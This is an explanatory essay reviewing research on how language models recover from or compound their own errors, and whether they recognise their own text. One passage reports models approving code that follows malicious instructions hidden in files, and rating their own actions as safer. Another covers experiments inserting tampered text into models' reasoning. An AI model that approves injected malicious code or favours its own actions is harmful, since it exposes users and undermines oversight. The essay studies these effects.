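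| 0 | permanent | 100% | 0.7% |

With a recovery rate of 0.2, the model is on track at step 500 in 95% of runs, but it completes all 500 steps without a mistake in only 0.7%. The 95% figure is what matters for a chain of thought, where only the final answer counts. If the output is a computer program in which every line has to work and nobody will revise it, the chance of success is closer to 0.7%.

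The calculation treats e and r as fixed, but errors may change both. Suppose first that an error becomes harder to undo the longer it stands, because more text comes to depend on it. Let the chance of recovery be 0.2 at the first step after the error, 0.1 at the next, 0.05 at the one after that, and so on. The chance of never recovering is then

`0.8 · 0.9 · 0.95 · 0.975 · ... ≈ 0.65`

About two thirds of errors become permanent, even though the model can recover at every step. Permanent errors now arise at a rate of about 0.01 × 0.65 = 0.0065 per step, and only about 4% of runs are still on track after 500 steps. The share of runs on track therefore decays exponentially again, at a rate equal to the error rate e times the share of errors that the model never undoes.

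Errors can also make new errors more likely. Let r stay at 0.2, but let e rise with the share s of errors so far:

`e = 0.01 + k · s`

In the long run, errors make up 4.8% of steps with k = 0, 20% with k = 0.2, and 52% with k = 0.4. A moderate feedback effect can therefore turn occasional errors into errors in about half of all steps, even if the model stays just as good at correcting each one.

Miranda suggests fitting both models to success rates at different lengths, but reports no results yet. Even a good fit would leave some doubt about the cause, since success rates can also level off when some problems are easy at any length and others are too hard at any length. Experiments that change the text a model continues from provide better evidence.

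### Evidence that errors fade

He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, tested exposure bias by varying the text a model had to continue. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the real article or the model itself. The model then wrote the next 20 words. The figures here come from their 2019 preprint, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*.

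If exposure bias is serious, the model should do better after real passages, and its advantage should grow with the length of the passage. The team scored the continuations with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with human-written references. They then divided the score after real passages by the score after other passages, so a value of 1 means that the other passages did no harm:

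| Passage | 20 words | 40 words | 60 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| Real text with its words shuffled | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |

The model's own text did no measurable harm at any length. Human raters also found little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave continuations of real 60-word passages an average of 3.61 for quality, and continuations of model-written ones 3.59. The gap in consistency with the context was slightly wider, 3.93 against 3.80, but it didn't grow with length either.

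Shuffling the words lowered quality, and replacing 30% of them at random lowered it by about 10%. To see whether this damage lasts, He and colleagues let the model keep writing after a shuffled passage before they scored it. The longer the model wrote, the smaller the loss. They call this self-recovery and suspect that it keeps a model's ordinary errors from accumulating.

The model recovered its fluency, but not necessarily its accuracy. After a shuffled passage from an article about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam, it wrote that a Wing Commander Marais had replaced Headlam in October 1942 and that the wing then scored nine victories. This reads like Wikipedia, but BLEU doesn't measure whether it is true. A model that ignored its context would also pass the test, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The passages were also short, and the model was tiny by today's standards, so the experiment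 is mainly of historical interest. Still, it refutes the idea that text must become increasingly garbled as a model continues from its own words.

He and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect little exposure bias. Imagine texts of two letters, of which half begin with A and half with B. A model predicts the second letter perfectly after B, but its probabilities are off by 0.4 after A. If the model itself begins with A in 90% of cases, its average errors are

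`on real beginnings: 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.20`

`on its own beginnings: 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36`

This would be a serious exposure bias, but He and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce such a model. If a model does better after B, then B was probably more common in its training data, so the model should also write B more often. This argument is persuasive for common beginnings but less so for rare mistakes. A model may make a certain mistake in 1% of its solutions when only 0.01% of its training texts contain it. It would then continue from that mistake a hundred times as often as it did in training, with little practice.

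More recent evidence comes from three faults that degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025, described in the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer contexts. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, which could put a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program. The third was a bug that sometimes made the operation for selecting the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

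Users complained for weeks before Anthropic found the causes. Anthropic says its tests didn't detect the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final answer will miss a stray Thai word that a user notices at once. The two faults in token selection closely match the chain above. They raised e from outside without changing the prompt, the earlier text or the model's weights.

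However, Anthropic gives no recovery rate, and there were other reasons for the tests to miss the faults. The routing error affected only about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, though the share reached 16% in the worst hour. At the initial rate, average accuracy would have fallen by at most about 0.8 points even if every affected answer had failed. A drop that small is easy to miss in a noisy test, and Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The postmortem therefore supports the claim that Claude often recovers, but doesn't show how much of the damage went unnoticed for that reason.

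### Evidence that errors build up

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors make its later errors more likely. They gave models a dictionary that matched many five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

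That alone would fit a constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn, since 0.955^15 is roughly 0.5. But the accuracy of individual turns also declined during a run. The researchers judged each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the total should be 50 but the model has written 52, adding 7 to get 59 counts as correct, so the decline doesn't simply come from one mistake carrying over into later totals.

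Errors could still become more frequent for reasons unrelated to earlier errors, such as the growing length of the context. Some runs may also be harder than others, and those runs would contain more errors both early and late. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

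With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level, so length alone does some harm. The drop was smaller in larger models, and the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect. But accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model's own earlier errors raise its error rate. Because the researchers controlled the share of errors, the result is good evidence that the errors cause the decline.

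They suggest that self-conditioning has the same origin as in-context learning, the useful ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model that has learned to produce the most likely continuation will follow the pattern of earlier answers, whether right or wrong, so a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely. This would explain why size doesn't help, since larger models are better at following patterns. Yang, Lee and colleagues gave a similar explanation for larger models' poor recovery from irrelevant thoughts.

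Errors can fade even when a model self-conditions. If a history with 10% errors leads to 6% errors in the next turns, the share of errors falls, and if it leads to 15%, the share rises. In the long run, the share settles where the error rate in new turns matches the rate in the history. This level may be high or low, and any effect of context length adds to it. The experiment used artificial errors, which a model may treat differently from its own, as Macar and colleagues found with planted sentences.

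When the Qwen3 models were set to reason before answering, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may approach each turn afresh because the system removes earlier reasoning from the context. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier answers.

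Their other tests give each explanation some support. Ordinary models still did worse after more errors when asked to write out a chain of thought, so written reasoning isn't enough to prevent the effect. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, which shows that hiding past errors can help without special training. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. A direct comparison would test the same thinking model with and without its faulty reasoning left in the history. If its accuracy stayed stable when the reasoning was left in, training would be the better explanation.

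Thinking also reduced errors within a single turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. These are models from 2025. If every uncorrected error led to a wrong total, GPT-5 must have made such errors on no more than about one in 10,000 numbers.

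Self-conditioning also appeared in more realistic tests where models act as agents, for example by shopping on a simulated website. But Sinha and colleagues present it as an observation about current models and don't claim that it is inherent in the architecture.

Sinha and colleagues connect their result with 2023 work on snowballing hallucinations, in which one false statement leads a model to make others that fit it. Suppose someone asks whether 91 is prime and the model begins with "Yes". To justify this answer, it has to claim that 7 doesn't divide 91, although 7 × 13 = 91. It might have rejected that claim if asked about it separately. If the model tries small divisors before it answers, it can find the factor 7 and avoid starting from a false answer.

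Repetition loops are a purer case because the repeated sentence need not be false. Each copy makes the pattern clearer and the next copy more likely. If the chance of breaking off is 50% after the first copy but only 5% after the third, a model that reaches the third copy will write about 20 more on average. In the chain, the error itself lowers r. Deleting too many cache entries sometimes starts loops too, and these may persist for the same reason.

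### Conditions that favour fading or build-up

He et al. damaged one passage and then let the model write undisturbed, so its recent context soon consisted of well-formed sentences. Sinha et al. spread errors over the whole history, in exactly the same format as the answer the model had to give next. This alone could explain much of why their results differ, since a model that follows the prevailing pattern in its context will recover when that pattern is mostly sound and go wrong when it is mostly faulty. One could test this by giving a model 50 turns with errors followed by 50 correct ones. If accuracy recovered as the correct turns accumulated, the same tendency to follow the prevailing pattern would explain both why self-conditioning occurs and why it fades.

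A model has no time to recover in this way if the fault keeps recurring. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a later fault in Claude Code, its programming tool. The company had meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug instead cleared it on every following turn as well, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". This fault didn't add errors to the context, but it repeatedly removed reasoning that the model needed to keep track of its work.

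Recovery also depends on whether later steps use the error. Later sentences don't build on a stray Thai word in an English answer. A wrong running total, however, carries into every later total, so the final result stays wrong unless the model adds up the numbers again or happens to make a second mistake that cancels the first. Without recalculation, r is close to zero for such a total, and LeCun's formula is a fair approximation. The same model may recover from nearly all its mistakes when it answers a series of unrelated questions, because no answer depends on another.

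To undo an error that later steps use, a model must have access to correct information and consult it. In the running-total task, the dictionary and all the words remain in the context, but whether a model returns to them may depend on its training. Teacher forcing gives it little practice at this, as exposure bias suggests. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the outcome of text it wrote itself, including text in which it made a mistake and then corrected it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a similar remedy for imitation learners, using an expert's advice instead of a reward. Reinforcement learning could help explain why the thinking models withstood a faulty history, but the available experiments don't isolate its effect.

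Recovery can also come from outside the model. Miranda is interested in systems that pair a language model with a strict checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the formal language Lean. If the checker rejects a step, the model can go back and try again, so the faulty step doesn't have to stay in the context. Suppose each step has a 1% error rate, and a checker catches 90% of errors and never rejects a correct step. The chance of 500 correct steps then rises from 0.7% to about 60%. With a checker that catches 99% of errors, it is about 95%. This assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as any other, which is plausible for a chance error but much less so for a step the model doesn't know how to do.

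## What recovery shows about reliance on the model's own outputs

When a model finishes an answer correctly after losing the image it was reasoning about, it is natural to think that it was working from its own text all along. Sun and colleagues concluded roughly this from their cache resets. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The experimenter removed the input partway through the answer.
2. The model still continued correctly.
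3. Only the self-generated text remained to carry the information from the input.
4. Therefore, the model was relying on that text.

Any of the first three steps can fail, and the fourth doesn't follow from them without a further assumption.

### Testing the premises

The first step holds fully only after a cache reset, since cache deletion can leave visual information in the surviving states.

The third step can fail for the same reason. The surviving states include those of the question, which the model didn't write. G. and Lindsey (*From Simulation to Enaction*, 2026) argue that a model can choose its topic before writing its first token and store that choice in the states of the user's words. They gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. The version trained as an assistant settled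 on the same topic far more often than the base version, which had only learned to predict text.

This shows that the choice is predictable, but not that the model has already made it. A model that picked the most likely food only when naming it would give equally uniform answers. Better evidence comes from an experiment, described below, that replaced the stored states. If the states of the question do hold a plan, a model could lose both the image and its own text and still continue from that plan.

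The second step means little if the model answered from general knowledge or had worked out the answer before the image was removed. In the latter case, the model relies on its text for the rest of the answer only in the trivial sense that it copies a result it obtained while it still had the image.

If the experimenter used a reset, the questions were unanswerable without the image, and the model still had work to do, the result shows that the model *can* continue from its text. To conclude that it normally does, we have to assume that it works the same way when the image is there. That assumption is doubtful because the text may be a backup that the model uses only when the image is gone, just as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small take over only when the main heads are removed.

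If a model recovers after part of its context is removed, the remaining context was sufficient for recovery and the removed part was no longer necessary. This doesn't show which part the model was using when it had both.

### Two kinds of recovery, opposite conclusions

The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion when the model's own text is damaged. Von Recum and colleagues planted faults in chains of thought but left the question intact, and most models still reached the right answer. Since the chains of thought were unreliable, that reasoning implies that these models were relying on the question.

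The two experiments used different models and tasks, and the planted faults left most of the earlier reasoning in place, so the results themselves don't conflict. But an argument that makes the text essential in one case and dispensable in the other can't be a good general test of reliance. A better test removes each source separately and then both together. With invented accuracies, the results might be:

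| | Own text intact | Own text replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Input present | 70% | 62% |
| Input removed | 66% | 15% |

Removing the input lowers the score by 4 points and replacing the text lowers it by 8, but doing both lowers it by 55. The model can largely make up for the loss of one source by using the other, so neither change alone measures how much the model relies on that source.

Losing both sources costs 55 points, but the two separate losses add up to only 12. The remaining 43 points are benefits that either source can provide alone:

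`shared = (70 − 15) − (70 − 66) − (70 − 62) = 43`

The measure R has the same problem. With 15% as the floor, the model keeps 93% (51/55) of the benefit without the input and 85% (47/55) without its own text. One team could report that the text provides 93% of the benefit, and another that the input provides 85%. Both would be right about how much each source can provide alone, but the figures can't be shares of reliance because they add up to 178%.

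If a study removes only the input, it can't distinguish this model from two very different ones (all figures are again invented):

| | Both intact | Input removed | Own text replaced | Both lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source backs up the other | 70% | 66% | 62% | 15% |
| The text does nearly all the work | 70% | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| Neither source matters much | 70% | 66% | 68% | 64% |

Removing the input lowers all three models' scores by 4 points. For the second model, the drop is 4 points whatever happens to the text, so the original argument's conclusion would be correct. The third model can get most answers from general knowledge or the wording of the question.

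Sun and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the left column of the two-by-two table, and von Recum and colleagues' to the top row. A full experiment would need to run all four conditions on the same model and questions, with the same cut points and a cache reset each time. The replacement text would also matter, because neutral filler of the same length removes the content, while a false derivation can also mislead the model and push its accuracy below the floor. If the input is still there, the model can redo the lost work, so its score depends on how many more tokens it is allowed to write.

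The shared part is easier to measure than the small losses. With 500 separate questions per condition, the 4-point loss would have a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The shared 43 points would have a standard error of about 4 points. Using the same questions in every condition would usually reduce both errors.

Even the full design doesn't show what the model does when nothing is missing, because two different processes could produce the same four numbers. The first model in the table might work from its text and use the image only when something seems wrong, or it might read the image at every step and use its text only when the image is gone.

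An experimenter can test which source the model relied on by making the sources disagree. In the earlier triangle problem, the drawing could show an angle of 60° while the model's text gives 80°. An answer of about 7.2 would then mean the model followed the drawing, and about 9.1 would mean it followed the text. However, an obvious contradiction may prompt the model to check an image it would otherwise have ignored.

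### Attention weights as evidence

Attention weights don't directly show which source a model uses. Part of the shift towards self-generated text that Sammani and Deligiannis measured occurs because that text keeps growing. Suppose a model has no preference for its own text and spreads its attention evenly over 800 visual tokens, 200 prompt tokens and whatever it has written. After 50 generated tokens, its own text receives 50/1,050, or 5%, of the attention. After 1,000 tokens it receives half, and the image's share has fallen from 76% to 40%.

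Averages over all heads could also hide a few heads that keep attending to the image. Sammani and Deligiannis recorded the strongest attention to the image in any layer and head at each step, and this declined too. They call this maximum an upper bound on the image's influence, but it only limits how strongly any one head attends to the image, not the combined effect of many heads or the image information that reaches a token indirectly.

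Indirect influence is the more serious problem. A head that attends to the word "triangle" may receive visual information held in that word's state, yet its weight counts as attention to text. Attention weights can also overstate influence, since attention sinks can take most of a head's weight and contribute almost nothing.

The curves also average over fewer answers at later token positions. Sammani and Deligiannis kept a position as long as at least 20% of the answers reached it, so the end of a curve comes only from the longest answers. If questions that produce long answers depend on the image more or less than other questions do, the average will change along the curve even if reliance on the image stays constant within each answer.

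They acknowledge that attention may not measure causal contribution. Their experiments that remove the image give better evidence about what the model needs, but because of the backup problem, they can't show what the model used before the removal.

### The content of the text and its author

A model can rely on its own text just by using the information in it. If its half-finished answer contains "AB = 6", that length is useful whoever wrote it. But a model might also give words extra weight because it wrote them, or because they appear where its own words normally do. When von Recum and colleagues swapped reasoning chains between models, authorship seemed to make little difference to accuracy, although the problems in their tests were easy for the stronger models.

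*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolates the effect of apparent authorship by placing the same error either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the inserted text gives the answer as 3. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own turn.

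Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

`blind spot = 1 − (accuracy, error in own turn) / (accuracy, error in user's message)`

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The tests included 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school-level word problems with planted errors, and 448 mathematics problems with errors that language models had made.

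The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many errors that they left uncorrected in their own turn, but it is less clear that authorship was the reason. An error in the user's message comes just before the model starts a new reply, whereas an error in its own turn comes in the middle of one. After "The answer is 3", the most ordinary continuation is to end the reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of role from that of position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role.

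Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This fits the simpler explanation, because the word keeps the model from stopping after the error, though it may also prompt the model to recheck its work. The effect is much larger than the gain of about one point that von Recum and colleagues saw after wrong steps, but their reasoning models already recovered from most wrong steps. Qwen3-14B can run with or without thinking. Its average accuracy after errors in its own turn was 11.7% without thinking, 86.8% without thinking but with "Wait" added, and 84.3% with thinking.

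Training also makes a large difference. DeepSeek finetuned two Llama models on 600,000 chains of reasoning that include corrections, and their blind spots were much smaller than those of the corresponding standard Llama models:

| Model | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82.9% | 97.1% | 88.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.0% | 13.4% | 0.5% |
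| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 45.8% | 68.9% | 31.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 11.3% | −3.1% | −5.0% |

A negative value means that the model did slightly better when the error was in its own turn. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training data, in which people and models mostly present finished answers. In five common datasets of this kind, the median example contained no words like "Wait" or "However", while the medians in two datasets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. Finetuning the smaller Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. This is better evidence than the word counts because Tsui changed the training and measured the effect.

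Tsui also looked for an internal cause in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Let h be the state at the last token of the error. The average difference between the two conditions gives a direction:

`d = average of (h in own turn − h in user's message)`

Subtracting a multiple of the direction d from the model's states while it processed an error in its own turn made it correct the error more often. Random directions of the same size generally had little effect. A direction computed from the word problems also worked on the other two sets, so its effect doesn't depend on the content of word problems. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the states along this direction, so "Wait" must work in some other way.

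At the strongest setting, the Llama model occasionally wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error. This suggests that the direction at least partly represents whether a turn has ended. Inserting a turn boundary without changing the author would help separate turn boundaries from authorship.

Planted errors may also exaggerate how much the role matters in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or may have failed to use it. They may have caught some errors more because they had a second attempt than because the role changed.

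In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions, such as code changes, that appeared either in the user's turn or in one of the model's own earlier turns. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one test, this placement made them five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

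Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the position of the text mattered more than the label. But the bias was strongest when the model had actually written the action, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had. Something about the model's own output apparently also contributes, such as its style or how closely it matches what the model would predict.

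A model's earlier answer can also influence it when it can still see the question. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and then asked for a final answer. Before the final answer, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", and usually added advice from an invented second model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When Gemma saw its first answer and got no advice, it never changed that answer.

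This comparison is direct evidence that the model's earlier text affects what it writes next. But when the model changes a hidden answer, it hasn't necessarily reconsidered. If it gives one of two options a probability of 80% and draws at random each time, two draws will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of cases. When the answer is shown, the model may simply copy it instead of drawing again. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model is copying a letter that appears in the context or defending a choice because it is its own.

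### How a model can tell that a text isn't its own

If authorship matters, the model needs some way to detect it. The blogger kindgracekind describes two possible ways, using the example of Claude writing "You're absolutely" and someone inserting "wrong" where Claude would have written "right". The model could detect a change of style or meaning in the text itself, as it might between two human writers. Or it could compare the inserted word with its stored states, which may contain information about the word it was about to write. The second method is less useful when the model gives several words similar probabilities, because it then has no strong prediction for the inserted word to contradict.

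In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested the second possibility on Claude models. The experimenter showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word such as "bread", then asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey then added a direction representing "bread" to the model's activations on the tokens of the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The words of the conversation stayed the same, but the model now accepted "bread" as intended more often, and in the published example it made up a reason for it. Lindsey compared this with two controls over 50 pairs of sentences and words. One added the direction for a different word, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The other added the right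 direction only after the prefilled word, during the follow-up question, to test whether the timing mattered. Adding it later didn't reduce the denials in the same way.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in Opus 4.1 it peaked slightly past the middle of the network. Lindsey concludes that the models check earlier activations for what they had intended to say. The result shows that states from before the word influence the model's judgment, but those states needn't contain an intention. The added direction may make the sentence itself seem related to bread, so a model that works out again what it would have answered would find "bread" a natural choice.

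Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, to rule out that the injection had overwritten the text. But a model could copy the words correctly even if the injection had changed how later layers represented their meaning. Lindsey also warns that the setting is artificial, that the results may depend on the prompt, and that these abilities are unreliable.

G. and Lindsey tested the same idea without adding any artificial direction. They prefilled the answer to the open prompt about food with "Haggis is" and asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone had prefilled the beginning. In five domains, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the keys and values stored for the user's words with those from a prompt that asked for a description of haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

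The reverse also worked. When the model had freely chosen a food, replacing its states with those from the haggis prompt could make it report a prefill that never happened. This happened in all eight domains, although the best moment for the replacement varied. It worked even when the researchers replaced the states after the model had finished its answer, so the model must make the comparison when asked.

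The replaced states, which G. and Lindsey interpret as a stored intention, were also computed from a different question. A model that reads them has in effect been asked about haggis, so it would treat an answer about haggis as normal and an answer about pizza as odd. It could do both by comparing the answer with the question. A stricter test would replace only the part of the states that represents the chosen topic and keep the original request.

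Even without being asked, models continue their own text differently. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, the uncertainty of the next-token distribution:

`H = −Σ p · log p`

The entropy H of a model's next-token prediction is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by each other, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. In Llama-3.1-70B, entropy was lower when the text was the model's own and, separately, when the text was in the assistant's turn. The difference in entropy between a model's own text and other models' text was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of H with natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

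Familiarity may be enough to explain what the title and abstract describe as recognition. A model's own text consists of words to which it assigns high probability, and the researchers found that unsurprising words make the next prediction more certain. When they moved the activations towards states associated with surprising words, the next prediction became less certain. An unlikely planted fault might therefore leave more alternatives open than the model's own mistake would. This could make the faulty reasoning easier to abandon, even if the model did not recognise who wrote it.

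### Noticing tampering and resisting it

A model can fail to identify inserted text as foreign and still not be persuaded by it, or it can identify the text as foreign and be persuaded anyway. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured both outcomes with harmless preferences, such as whether a model favours independent games or blockbusters. They kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer in all seven rewordings, then inserted text supporting the other option into the model's thinking, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

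They counted resistance when the model's final position didn't follow the inserted text, and detection when it later answered that the text wasn't its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged untouched text. But the two outcomes often came apart:

| Where the text was inserted | Resisted without detecting | Detected but followed anyway |
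|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier turn | 28% | 4% |

If a model resists inserted text without detecting it, this suggests that the model returned to its usual preference because of what the text argued for, regardless of who wrote it. A model that detects the insertion but follows it anyway suggests that text can influence a model even when the model can identify it as foreign. However, the model judged whether the text was foreign only after continuing from it, so it may have noticed the insertion too late to resist. Across eight models, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08).

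Detection and resistance also depended on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted thinking, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their resistance showed little consistent change. Resistance depended much more on whether the text argued for or against the model's usual preference. A model had little reason to depart from text that agreed with that preference.

Detection rates depend heavily on how the researchers ask. With the most helpful prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its thinking. But when models just had to continue a conversation in which a turn had been replaced, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

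A model can correctly judge whether it wrote something for reasons other than recognising its own work. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work as their own, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned even most of its successes. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a clue. Removing the tags substantially changed the verdicts.

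These cues could also bias the results of the two-by-two design. If the replacement text differs from the model's own in style or formatting, or contradicts an established preference, the model may return to the input more readily than it would after its own mistake. The score with the text replaced would then be too high, and the model's own text would seem less important than it is. An experimenter could check this by comparing how often the model returns to the input after two replacements with the same false content, one written by a person and one resampled from the model.
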